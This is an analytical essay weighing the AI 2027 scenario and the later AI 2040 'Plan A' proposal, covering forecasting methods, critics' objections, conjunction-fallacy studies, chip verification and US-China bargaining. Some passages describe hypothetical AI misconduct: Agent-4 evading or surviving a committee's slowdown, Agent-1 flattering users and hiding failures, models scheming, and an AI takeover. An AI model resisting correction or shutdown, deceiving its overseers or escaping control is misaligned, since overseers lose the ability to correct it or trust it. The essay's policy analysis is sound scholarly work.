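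Some readers had assumed a much simpler process, in which the team built models and then wrote a story around the output. One person who explained the scenario to people outside AI research found them extremely surprised to hear that the supplements had not generated it "in any meaningful sense". Kokotajlo called that description false. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, offered a milder one, comparing the timelines forecast to a rough estimate that a blogger makes halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought this was somewhat accurate but undersold the work, since the team had written the story and the supplements in parallel and revised both for months. Habryka did not claim to speak for the team, but he said that if they disagreed with him, they were probably confused about the sources of their own beliefs.

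The AI Futures Project's *Research* page states that AI 2027 "relies on several key forecasts" and presents the supplements as detailed research supporting its predictions. A reader could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the forecasts came first.

Kokotajlo's account both helps and weakens the defence. If the timelines model did not produce the story, a bug in the model does not refute the story. But the model then can't support the story much either, because the people whose opinion it tests also chose its inputs. An outside group, FutureSearch, did supply some independent forecasts. The check moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028, a small discrepancy, but the story stayed the same.

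The table is also a poor guide to which supplements matter for policy. The compute supplement fed into the story most directly. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates chip production from supply-chain bottlenecks and uses such estimates to justify the scenario's training runs, but those were the figures the team could most easily change. The AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast* also shaped the plot. It lists candidate goals, including the goals developers write down, the goals they intend, a distorted version of either, and a drive to score well in training. The team picked the one it thought most likely, though several others would have suited the story equally well. The takeoff and timelines supplements may change the policy advice far more, but the team mostly used those models to check what it already believed.

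### Readers who say the date hardly matters

Some readers defend the scenario more strongly than Kokotajlo does. One of them, responding to a long technical critique of the timelines model, accepted much of it but argued that the policy concerns were the same whether AI research became autonomous in 2026 or 2033. The reader said that once AI systems do the research, even leading human researchers will understand it only superficially, and companies will have the same incentives to ignore early signs of misaligned behaviour. The reader hoped sceptics would not use the faulty date to argue against regulation.

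This argument is persuasive about the concerns, but the best response to the same concern may depend on when the danger is expected. A government that expects autonomous AI research next year can impose emergency security rules and perhaps order a pause. If it expects the same thing in seven years, it can train inspectors, negotiate with China and fund safety research that takes most of a decade.

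Another defence is that the model's flaws, though real, don't settle much about how people should act. A critic who writes under the name titotal had objected to people making serious life decisions based on what he considered a shoddy model, and recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. A defender who works on AI governance replied that people always act on some model, and that someone who ignores AI 2027 and stays in the same job is relying on an unstated forecast that the future will look roughly like the present. The defender also argued that people who are extremely uncertain about AGI should still see a substantial chance of it arriving within a lifetime. Given that chance, the defender thought a few years of lower savings or a student leaving university for AI safety work were reasonable hedges, since people can recover from them if AGI comes late.

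How good the model has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an early measure gains 10 units if AGI comes soon and wastes 2 if it does not. The measure is worthwhile whenever the chance of early AGI exceeds 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%, so a forecaster whose crude model can't distinguish 20% from 50% can still recommend it. If a false alarm would waste 10 units as well, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same model no longer settles the question. The defence therefore works for precautions that waste little if AGI comes late, but it is much weaker for a trillion-dollar race or a treaty that might provoke a confrontation. The defender partly concedes this, allowing that in governance overreacting could do more harm than reacting too late.

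The defender's remarks on governance are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the date is illustrative. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state-level policy at once, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to build expertise first. A plan designed for both cases may serve neither well. This is a good reason to act on an imperfect forecast instead of waiting for a perfect one, but it also means that such decisions depend on the date. Lifland told AXRP that the team changed its model in response to some of titotal's objections, but that he rejected nearly all of the arguments against doing this kind of forecasting at all.

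### Three claims in one defence

People who call the detail illustrative may mean that the minor details do not matter, that the headline points are the most likely ones, or that the conclusion holds even if the headline points are wrong. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The team makes a good case that the minor details do not matter. Lifland can name the parts he considers improbable and explain why a substitute would lead to the same outcome. One exception came up in the launch discussion of *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, the committee locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use. A reader asked why Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity and would know that it had been caught, does nothing to stop this. Kokotajlo said that he had considered the objection and kept the plot as it was, because Agent-4 might be far better at AI research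 than at corporate politics, the committee might act out of its sight, and an attempt to escape would be very risky for it. He accepted that readers could still count the point against the ending's plausibility. The spend-the-lead conclusion depends on this seemingly minor detail. If a misaligned system can block a slowdown, the front-runner has to slow down before it builds such a system, and so before it has the clearest evidence of danger.

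The claim that the headline points are the most likely ones is true of some of them. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year and close to the rest of the team's. The single dominant company is harder to defend. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, so they assumed that one company would stay ahead. As publication approached, they saw the race getting closer but kept OpenBrain's lead to avoid another large rewrite. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely and says the team could probably have foreseen it. He expects that companies in a close race would have less time to keep a powerful model to themselves and would be racing each other as well as China. Power might also be less concentrated, since several companies could check one another.

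Misalignment is the most important headline point, and no supplement estimates how likely it is. The goals supplement comes closest, but it compares the kinds of goals an AI might have, not the odds that developers succeed at aligning it. When the interviewer asked how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said this was probably just their median view going in. He describes himself as "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. Forecasters are entitled to write down their best guess, but a reader who expects alignment to be manageable gets a vivid account of the opposite view and little evidence for it.

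The team has given the least support for the claim that the conclusion survives even if the headline points are wrong. Kokotajlo's remark about the implications concerned a delay of about one year, but the team's own uncertainty is much wider. In the interview, Lifland puts the 75th percentile of his forecast for fully automated coding in the late 2030s, perhaps 2040. Advice that still applies after a one-year delay may not apply after a delay of ten years or more. It is also unclear which implications Kokotajlo meant, since AI 2027 disclaims any recommendation and so contains no specific advice to test against a longer delay.

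The AI Futures Project comes closest to stating a conclusion in its January 2026 post. It says there that it believed in April 2025, and still believes, that AGI and superintelligence might come soon and that people should therefore be prepared, though it cannot confidently predict a specific year. This preparation conclusion holds even if the timeline shifts by several years in either direction. It also still holds after the team's later revisions, including the slightly shorter timelines in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

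Some of the team's own remarks suggest that the other conclusions do depend on the scenario's details. The same January post describes takeoff as at least as important to forecast as the arrival date. In the interview, Lifland says slower takeoffs feel less pressing because people can do something about them later, which is a reason to give different advice if takeoff is slow. The team also tried and failed to write a realistic slowdown ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months.

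Kokotajlo limits this defence by saying that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines work had persuaded them that 2027 was no longer plausible. This shows that he never regarded the year as merely illustrative, although he was willing to publish one that he thought somewhat too early. It does not prove that the policy advice depends on the date, because a team whose stated goal is predictive accuracy would want to correct an implausible year even if the advice stayed the same.

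## The case that the detail carries the argument

Kokotajlo and his team may regard most of their detail as replaceable, but that detail can still be why readers believe the conclusion. Critics argue that detail makes a story feel more probable than the evidence supports. They also argue that the plot rules out options before anyone discusses policy, and that readers remember the plot and forget the caveats.

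### Why a detailed story feels likely

A chain of events can never be more probable than any single event in it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people, including professional forecasters, often judge the chain to be more probable.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations that year. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for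 the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

A question about oil had a similar but smaller effect. The average estimated probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22%, and it rose to 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in prices. In a separate study, students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to one caused by an earthquake in California.

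The effect depends partly on the causal link between the events. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the cause and effect together. Scenarios also link events by cause and effect. A reader who finds it obvious that China would race harder after stealing an American model may conclude that both the theft and the race are likely, when they only have reason to think that the race would follow the theft.

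A defender could reply that the group asked about Poland had more information, because the question reminded them of a way relations could break down. The design does not rule this out, though it does rule out another innocent explanation. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments comes closer to ruling out the reminder, because the same people saw all the statements at once. When 96 students ranked predictions about a college runner, 76% ranked a fast second half combined with a mile in under four minutes above at least one of those two events on its own. Both effects probably influence readers of AI 2027. Someone who had never considered that China might steal a model has a good reason to raise her estimate of it, but she cannot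 easily separate that reason from the appeal of a well-made story.

Tversky and Kahneman see uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to judge probability. One reason is that a chain of likely steps seems more probable than an equally likely outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Their example is a careful plan, whose success is easier to picture than its failure. The warning applies to stories of both disaster and rescue, because a reader can follow a takeover, or a treaty that holds for a decade, more easily than she can add up everything that might interrupt it.

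Writing more scenarios does not necessarily help. Philip Tetlock, who studied the accuracy of political experts, had some of them imagine a range of possible futures for Canada, which then seemed at risk of breaking up, and for the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, because every outcome seemed more likely. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen. Open-minded experts on the topic were affected most, while those committed to one big theory dismissed the odd possibilities and did better.

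Tetlock's experts considered many futures, and the inflation in their probabilities was spread across all of them, so dividing by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%. Someone who reads a single scenario may inflate only that one's probability, and has no total to check it against. The finding also suggests that knowing a lot about AI policy does little to prevent this error.

Neither study used a story about AI, and both measured beliefs rather than policy choices. An inflated estimate changes the advice only if it crosses the threshold at which a measure becomes worthwhile. Suppose a measure is worth taking when the chance of early AGI exceeds 17%. A reader whose evidence supports 12%, but who inflates it as much as Tetlock's experts did, will estimate 19% and support the measure by mistake. A reader whose evidence supports 30% would support it even without the inflation.

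### How the plot narrows the choice

OpenBrain's committee has to choose between racing and slowing down because of events that AI 2027 sets up earlier in the plot. China has stolen Agent-2, no other American company is close enough to matter, and the President has declined to nationalise OpenBrain. Changing those events might remove the dilemma, while changing who votes or how the warning reached the press would not affect it.

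DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Without the theft, it would still be about six months behind when the committee votes, if it had to follow OpenBrain's path at the same pace. With the theft, the gap is two months. The slowdown ending relies on solving alignment in two or three months, so the theft turns a pause that would keep America ahead into one that might lose it the lead. One month of safety work would fit within either lead and two years within neither, so the theft changes the decision only if the work takes between about two and six months, as the slowdown ending assumes.

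Max Harms expects a close race even if China does not steal a model's weights. He wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* under his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. He doubts that China would use up its spies on stealing weights by February 2027, and thinks it would rather steal algorithms. But he expects the front-runner's competitors to be less than two months behind in any case, and would not be surprised if China had caught up or moved ahead by August 2027. He concludes that the theft matters little to the overall story, but this conclusion depends on expecting a short lead.

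Harms objects more strongly to the assumption of a single front-runner. He says the leading American companies will stay close together because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and because companies have to release models to attract staff and investors. If five American companies were within a month of one another and the nearest Chinese developer were six months behind, the country could pause for three months without losing its lead. No single company could do the same, because the other four would overtake it and one of them might build the dangerous system anyway. A vote inside one company would therefore not be enough, since only the government, or the companies acting together, could decide whether to slow all five at once.

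AI 2027 has to deal with this problem in its slowdown ending. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies, and most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain. Lifland told AXRP that a close field might also shrink by itself, since a company with slightly better AI could buy chips from weaker rivals or become the government's favourite. If he is right, the story's single front-runner could emerge late in the race even if no company has a clear lead today.

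The government could also act earlier. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 depicts an incompetent government influenced by corporate lobbyists, and that the team was working on a new branch with a competent one. If officials had placed inspectors inside OpenBrain in 2026, with power to stop training whenever a model failed an agreed test, they would have faced their first decision over Agent-1 or Agent-2, before the theft and while humans still did much of the research. They could have held development at that level, demanded better security, or approached China before either country had a superhuman AI researcher.

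But the evidence would have been weaker too. Agent-1 flatters its users and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides a failure, and many officials would refuse to halt a major industry over that. Early action also need not be cautious, since Aschenbrenner wants the government involved early so that America can win. Earlier intervention would therefore have given officials more options without determining which they should take. The pseudonymous critic SE Gyges lists several that the plot leaves out, including a ban on arms contracts for AI companies, development by an international consortium, and strict criteria that a system must meet before launch.

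A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine calls the leaders' behavior in the race ending extremely unrealistic. The committee is jubilant about the chance to beat China, and the President prefers victory to a bargain. The reviewer argues that great powers fear anything that might upset nuclear deterrence and would want to verify each other's abilities. He adds that an arms race requires small differences in ability before takeoff to become very large ones later and to give one country a decisive strategic advantage. If leaders put stability first, a deal becomes much more attractive, although neither of the committee's two options is a verified delay.

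The review also quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who accuses the scenario of "burying critical assumptions, burying leverage points for action". This is too harsh for a text with an open fork and many footnotes, but it is fairer to the part before the fork, where the vote comes with an alternative but the theft and the President's hesitation do not. The reviewer struggles to say what a responsible leader should do, and sees reasonable objections to a pause, to global governance and to national regulation. Critics can show that the plot leaves out options more easily than they can show that one of those options is better.

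Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly to work out what success would require and partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. One reader who welcomed the scenario still thought the two endings came across as a rhetorical device and wanted a third, about a different concern. Harms regards only the race ending as realistic. He also doubts that the decision in the story would be so clear, because he expects the warnings to be ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore them. He thinks Agent-4 would have read AI 2027, foreseen the vote and arranged to survive it.

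### What readers took from the story

SE Gyges argues that most people have taken AI 2027 as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and as a warning about China rather than about unsafe AI. Gyges blames the thriller elements, since a Chinese rival drives most of the plot and draws attention away from the safety problem.

The critic's main evidence is columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Vice President JD Vance, in which Vance indicated he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and wondered whether China would keep going and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

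One defender replied that the story has a different message, that whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters far more than who builds it. China does not pause in either ending, and its AI is misaligned in both. The outcome depends on whether the Americans slow down, and they lose everything if they do not. The defender also conceded that if most readers had taken the story the other way, Kokotajlo's mission had mostly failed.

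Another reader thought the critic was being unfair to Vance. American officials had seen new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, the reader argued, so the Vice President hardly needed a scenario to teach him that, and it was encouraging that he did not dismiss a pause at once. This is a good reply to the claim that AI 2027 caused his view, which one interview could not establish anyway. But Vance's answer matches only part of the plot. He raised the worry that China would not pause, which the scenario supports, and did not mention that in the slowdown ending America pauses and still comes out ahead.

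SE Gyges makes the stronger point that, in the plot, only the American AI ever turns out to be aligned, and only if the Americans slow down, so a safe outcome and an American victory always occur together. Readers therefore can't tell from the story which of the two the authors care about. A third ending could have separated them, for instance one in which China slows down and aligns its AI while the United States races ahead with a misaligned one. The defender sketched this case in the exchange and said that the American system would then destroy the world or sell it out to China. If the published scenario had included this ending, readers would have found it much harder to treat AI 2027 as an argument for winning.

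The critic also suspects that the story serves OpenAI's interests, because its plot gives the leading company its rivals' computing power. But Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns, and the text says its authors do not want to bring about what it depicts. The objection about the endings doesn't depend on the authors' motives, because anyone can check it against the plot.

### Smooth stories and unlikely events

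Harms, who admires AI 2027 and recommends it, calls it "unrealistically smooth". AI 2027 proceeds step by step, each time choosing what seems most plausible next. People who plan building work or software this way tend to finish late, because each step seems likely to go well but something still goes wrong. Harms's examples include tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, and a war between a superpower and its neighbour.

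Harms argues that these shocks do not cancel out, because a lucky breakthrough can speed AI up less than firm regulation or the collapse of a civilisation can slow it down. This is one reason his median estimate for humans losing control is 2030 or 2031, although the most likely single story puts it around the end of 2027. He predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight because some unlikely event it left out would have happened.

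Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises. He says they are hard to add because any particular shock is very unlikely to happen as written, so including one would have given critics an easy target.

Whether a scenario runs smoothly affects its policy conclusions as well as its dates. Harms's version of 2027 includes a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and supply problems that slow the companies down. A treaty or a timed pause might work well in a calm year and fail in that one, so a calm scenario is a weak test of either policy. Even with these shocks, Harms thinks the world is on a dangerous path and should slow down, partly because he thinks things are more likely to go well if superintelligence arrives after 2030 than before.

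Defenders of scenarios reply that any real future consists of unlikely specifics, so improbable details cannot count against a story. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, made roughly this point to Lifland, who added that a vaguer account is more likely to be true, but that working through events in detail gives people specific claims to discuss.

The reply refutes the objection that AI 2027 is worthless because it will not happen exactly as written. It also explains why Harms could go through the scenario month by month and say where he disagreed. Nobody could do that with a statement that competition in AI may become dangerous. Lifland admits, however, that he was disappointed that few people responded with alternative scenarios of the quality the team had hoped for.

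The reply that a story needs some details is much weaker against the charge that the plot determines the options. If that were the only reason for the details, we would expect them to push the plot in various directions. In AI 2027, the theft and the President's hesitation both push towards a hurried choice, and the lack of a close American rival lets one committee make it. There were reasons for each detail, but other, equally plausible details could have led to a choice among more than two options, or to no single moment of choice.

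Being checkable also helps the forecast more than it helps the advice. People will be able to see whether China steals an American model in 2027, but not whether racing or slowing down would have ended better, because only one of the two can happen.

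## The case that writing out the detail exposes the assumptions

The AI Futures Project also defends detail as a way of testing policy. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, the team asks anyone with a proposal for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which that proposal makes the world better. It expects many proposals to fail this test, because the writer has to keep saying what happens next. Similarly, a general's colleagues can find the flaws in an invasion plan if it names the beach, the harbour and the units that will dig in against a counterattack, but not if it says only that everyone will land and drive to the capital.

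### Flaws that a story brings out

Some proposals turn out to have almost no content. A person who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when she tries to write the first year of it, that she has little in mind beyond approval of democracy. The team calls such phrases applause lights. Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. For example, governments might respond to AGI with retraining because workers displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of jobs. In a concrete story, the writer has to say what the new jobs are, whether there are enough of them, and how long they last once automated researchers turn to robotics.

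"Beat China in an AGI race" has a different fault, because it doesn't say what America should do after winning. The team quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks "Then what?" If America shows off its AGI and China starts a crash programme that will catch up in a year, America could sabotage the programme, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the growth. These policies carry different dangers. Aschenbrenner's answer is the bargain he would offer China, but the slogan doesn't include it.

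A story can also depend on someone who ignores his own incentives for no stated reason. The team asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Two countries that sign a treaty on AI safety would probably both look for ways out of it, so a story in which neither tries has a gap. One reader objected that the test fails with leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls, in the reader's view, are driven more by ego than by national interest. The team accepts that people and governments sometimes act against their interests, but it wants the writer to explain why.

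The team uses legal liability for AI companies as its example of a policy that misses the main problem. It tests the policy in AI 2027, at the point where OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. A strict liability law from 2026 might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it would hardly settle this decision. Liability deters a company by making it expect to pay for the harm it does, so it stops working if the harm would leave no court to hear the case.

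The team concedes that this result depends on the story. If the main danger is people misusing AI, the courts survive the harm and liability may do a lot of good. The team accepts that a modest measure need not solve the whole problem. It suggests that supporters of such a measure find a story in which it matters, then ask how much they had to change the most likely story to get there. These concessions matter because critics complain that AI 2027's plot leaves out options, and a policy that fails in that plot has failed in one possible world, which the team chose.

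The best evidence for the method comes from the team's own drafting. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. So it added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" to an earlier part of the story, and it says this discovery changed its real-world policy priorities. The general need was already known. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog lists a MIRI paper from November 2024 on mechanisms for verifying international AI agreements. But someone writing a dated story has to have the technology ready before the signing, a detail that someone arguing for a treaty can leave out.

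The team admits that the method has drawbacks besides hiding which details the conclusions depend on. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. Writers can also become overconfident because they have described most of the story concretely and glossed over the parts that still confuse them. The team thinks abstract arguments leave people more confused than scenarios do, but it offers no evidence for this. It relies on outside reviewers to find the remaining gaps.

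It names anchoring as perhaps the biggest risk, because a detailed story can seem too likely to both its writer and its readers. The team's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions. That should help find policies that work in several worlds, but it may not correct the writer's sense of the odds, since Tetlock's experts gave worse estimates after imagining many futures.

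### What AI 2040 needs to be true

Nine months later the group published its own plan, AI 2040, in this form. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it but is not credited as a co-author, explains in Astral Codex Ten that its America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The plan therefore depends on America making good decisions, which the scenario assumes.

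| What the plan needs | Support for it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| America makes wise choices for a decade | None, because the story stipulates it | There is no deal, or a badly run one |
| China agrees to joint regulation | It shares the fear of losing control, and it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it | There is no deal |
| The two governments locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips | Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace other chips | Either side could train dangerous AI unseen |
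| A secret project on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to win | The team's model of covert projects | A cheater could win before the others have finished their safety work |
| Nobody finds a cheap way to build dangerous AI | Both governments hold back new algorithms | Control of large data centres no longer controls AI |
| The deal lasts into the late 2030s | Mixed precedents: the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, the Iran deal for barely two years | The race resumes |

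The chip count looks like the most technical of these. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could direct every new chip to a licensed customer. They would move existing chips to licensed sites that the other government may audit. Developers could not get around this by using home computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The team estimates that a developer would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train a single leading model.

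But the estimate of how much computing power China could secretly obtain also depends on the assumption that the United States carries out the policies competently. Under that assumption, the AI Futures Project is 80% confident that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group's list of open questions. An ordinary, distracted American government would presumably miss more.

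The inspectors' equipment is another weak point. Alexander says it would take one or two years to develop. Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment is gloomier. According to that assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the story goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Cost seems a smaller obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox report that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

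The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that cheating would not be worth the trouble. A reader replied that China might gain from cheating even if it never won, because the deal would slow America down in the meantime. This weakens the claim that China has no reason to cheat, but it is a weaker objection to the plan, which can still work if a cheater never catches up. The scenario's team says that many members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and that they still have substantial uncertainty.

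The same post identifies which details in this part of the story matter. In the scenario, the two governments become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent theft of model weights, and then resume building larger models. That date is not load-bearing, because governments that were still unsure could stay paused. The assumption that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible is "somewhat loadbearing". Labels like these would have helped readers of AI 2027.

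### A cheap breakthrough

Controls on data centres work only as long as dangerous AI needs data centres. In the launch discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The plan's requirement that companies make their research public increases this danger. The participant wanted criminal penalties for spreading new knowledge about AI.

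One of the scenario's authors replied that the team was open to tougher restrictions if governments had the will, but that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if the two governments kept such an algorithm to themselves, since each could then run it without the other knowing. Keeping it secret from everyone else would therefore not keep the deal stable.

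Plan A mostly relies on the rarity of sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading models use. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which cites the team's takeoff model, such improvements have a low base rate. That is reassuring over two or three years, but the plan needs the rate to stay low for ten, while many more AI systems do research. Those systems would, however, be working under rules designed to slow this kind of progress.

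The authors had hoped that those rules would lead companies to invest less in new algorithms, since they would have to publish them. But a participant in the launch discussion said that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, had conceded on a podcast that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown has to come from regulators.

Another participant wrote a story to test whether regulators could slow algorithmic progress. India's leading AI company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use, and some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased European models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it makes any progress with the Indians, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. Months later there are signs that the models scheme more,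 and the President has to threaten other leaders over a test score while the Australian prime minister presses him about a war. The participant doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold this way and would prefer to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

This effectively applies scenario scrutiny to its inventors' own ideas. The story of the Indian paper shows that regulators trying to hold back dangerous algorithms would need to notice subtle changes early and win arguments about them quickly. The policy sounds reasonable when stated as a principle, without these requirements. Both stories are guesses, but the sceptical one assumes only an ordinary bureaucracy.

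### What happens to the computing power if the deal breaks

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model the AI 2027 team had once adapted, thinks the plan creates a danger while it is working. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures. The plan holds back algorithms but lets computing power grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030. Computing power therefore grows about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

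If the deal then collapsed, AI systems that do AI research could use all of this. Davidson uses the team's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes the intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases make it 25 times faster, so in 2033 a year-long explosion would take about two weeks. Four make it about 600 times faster, so in 2040 it would take less than a day.

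The paper's list of open questions gives a slightly different figure. With a tenth of the computing power, the explosion would be six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Applied in reverse to the 100-fold increase, that interval shortens a year to between about six days and a month. Even a month leaves governments very little time to respond. A country leaving the deal could also start using, almost at once, published algorithms that companies are not allowed to use.

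The team's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and its chips stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. Davidson doubts that either side could detect a violation and destroy the equipment within days, but he worries most that the wronged country would choose not to. It would lose its own data centres in return, and later its chip factories and robots too, which by then make up most of the physical economy. A leader who hesitated for a few days might already have lost. As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval.

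He prefers to start with the opposite arrangement, in which governments cap computing power and let algorithms improve slowly. Its drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller, more opaque ones. He argues that governments could add computing power later but would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had already built.

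The authors knew about the problem because Davidson had raised it on a draft. Their list of scenarios they would like someone to write now includes a version of the plan that limits computing power, which they say may be easier to enforce. In the launch discussion, one of them called it one of about five plans that compete with the published one. The debate has therefore moved from whether to make a deal to what the deal should restrict, and a vaguer proposal might not have produced that progress.

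How much the dry tinder counts against the plan depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson notes that if extinction is 99% likely anyway, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. If the risk is 10% and a shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent an explosion, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avert.

Friedman reports that the authors estimate a roughly 48% chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose that either outcome counts as a breakdown, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds. This 5% and the other risk levels here are invented for illustration. If the risk without any deal is 40%, the plan is the better choice unless a breakdown raises the risk above about 78%. If the risk without a deal is 10%, the plan is the worse choice once a breakdown raises the risk above about 15%. The same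 chance of breakdown can therefore be acceptable to someone who thinks the risk without a deal is high, but lead someone who thinks it is low to reject the plan.

### The bargain between Washington and Beijing

Friedman accepts that both governments could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but he does not think this shared fear would lead to a deal both could accept. They would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets capability limits, who inspects sites linked to the military, and who gets the gains. The plan attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would be least willing to give. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

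By Davidson's figures, the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China about 8%. Under the plan, those shares become 35% and 20% by 2040. American negotiators would have to accept going from about ten times China's computing power to less than twice as much. Davidson worries that if the deal then failed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race, but he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

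China may not want the deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China is a confident, rising power, perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in electricity, batteries and industrial robots, and may see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. An AI Futures Project author replied that if China caught up, or failed to see that a lag of a few months could be fatal, that would significantly undermine the team's argument for why China would want a deal, but would also make it more plausible that the United States would want one. The reply is fair, but whichever country is ahead would still have to agree to give up its lead.

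The essay's main objection is that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American ones want a ban, and the matter reaches the President, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. The critic asks why either country would accept an arrangement that puts its economy at a rival's mercy. Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar to show when someone has launched, whereas the signal in AI would be the judgement of experts who often disagree.

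The author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, still thought its choice was best, and would welcome a better proposal. The author added that transparency and mutual vulnerability improve on the status quo even if governments have to muddle through case by case. That may be true of a deal in force, but it does not answer the critic's point that governments might refuse to sign one. The author was more flexible about privacy. The critic feared that governments would read everything people type into AI systems, and the author said the plan would still work fairly well if companies stored much less of that text, and even without a ban on publishing model weights.

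Friedman also thinks the plan assumes each government has the other's strengths. In the plan, America suddenly commands its industry as China does, although its laboratories are privately owned and Congress, the courts and the states all have a say, while China becomes as open to outside auditors as America. He would begin with crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and treat Plan A as a distant endpoint.

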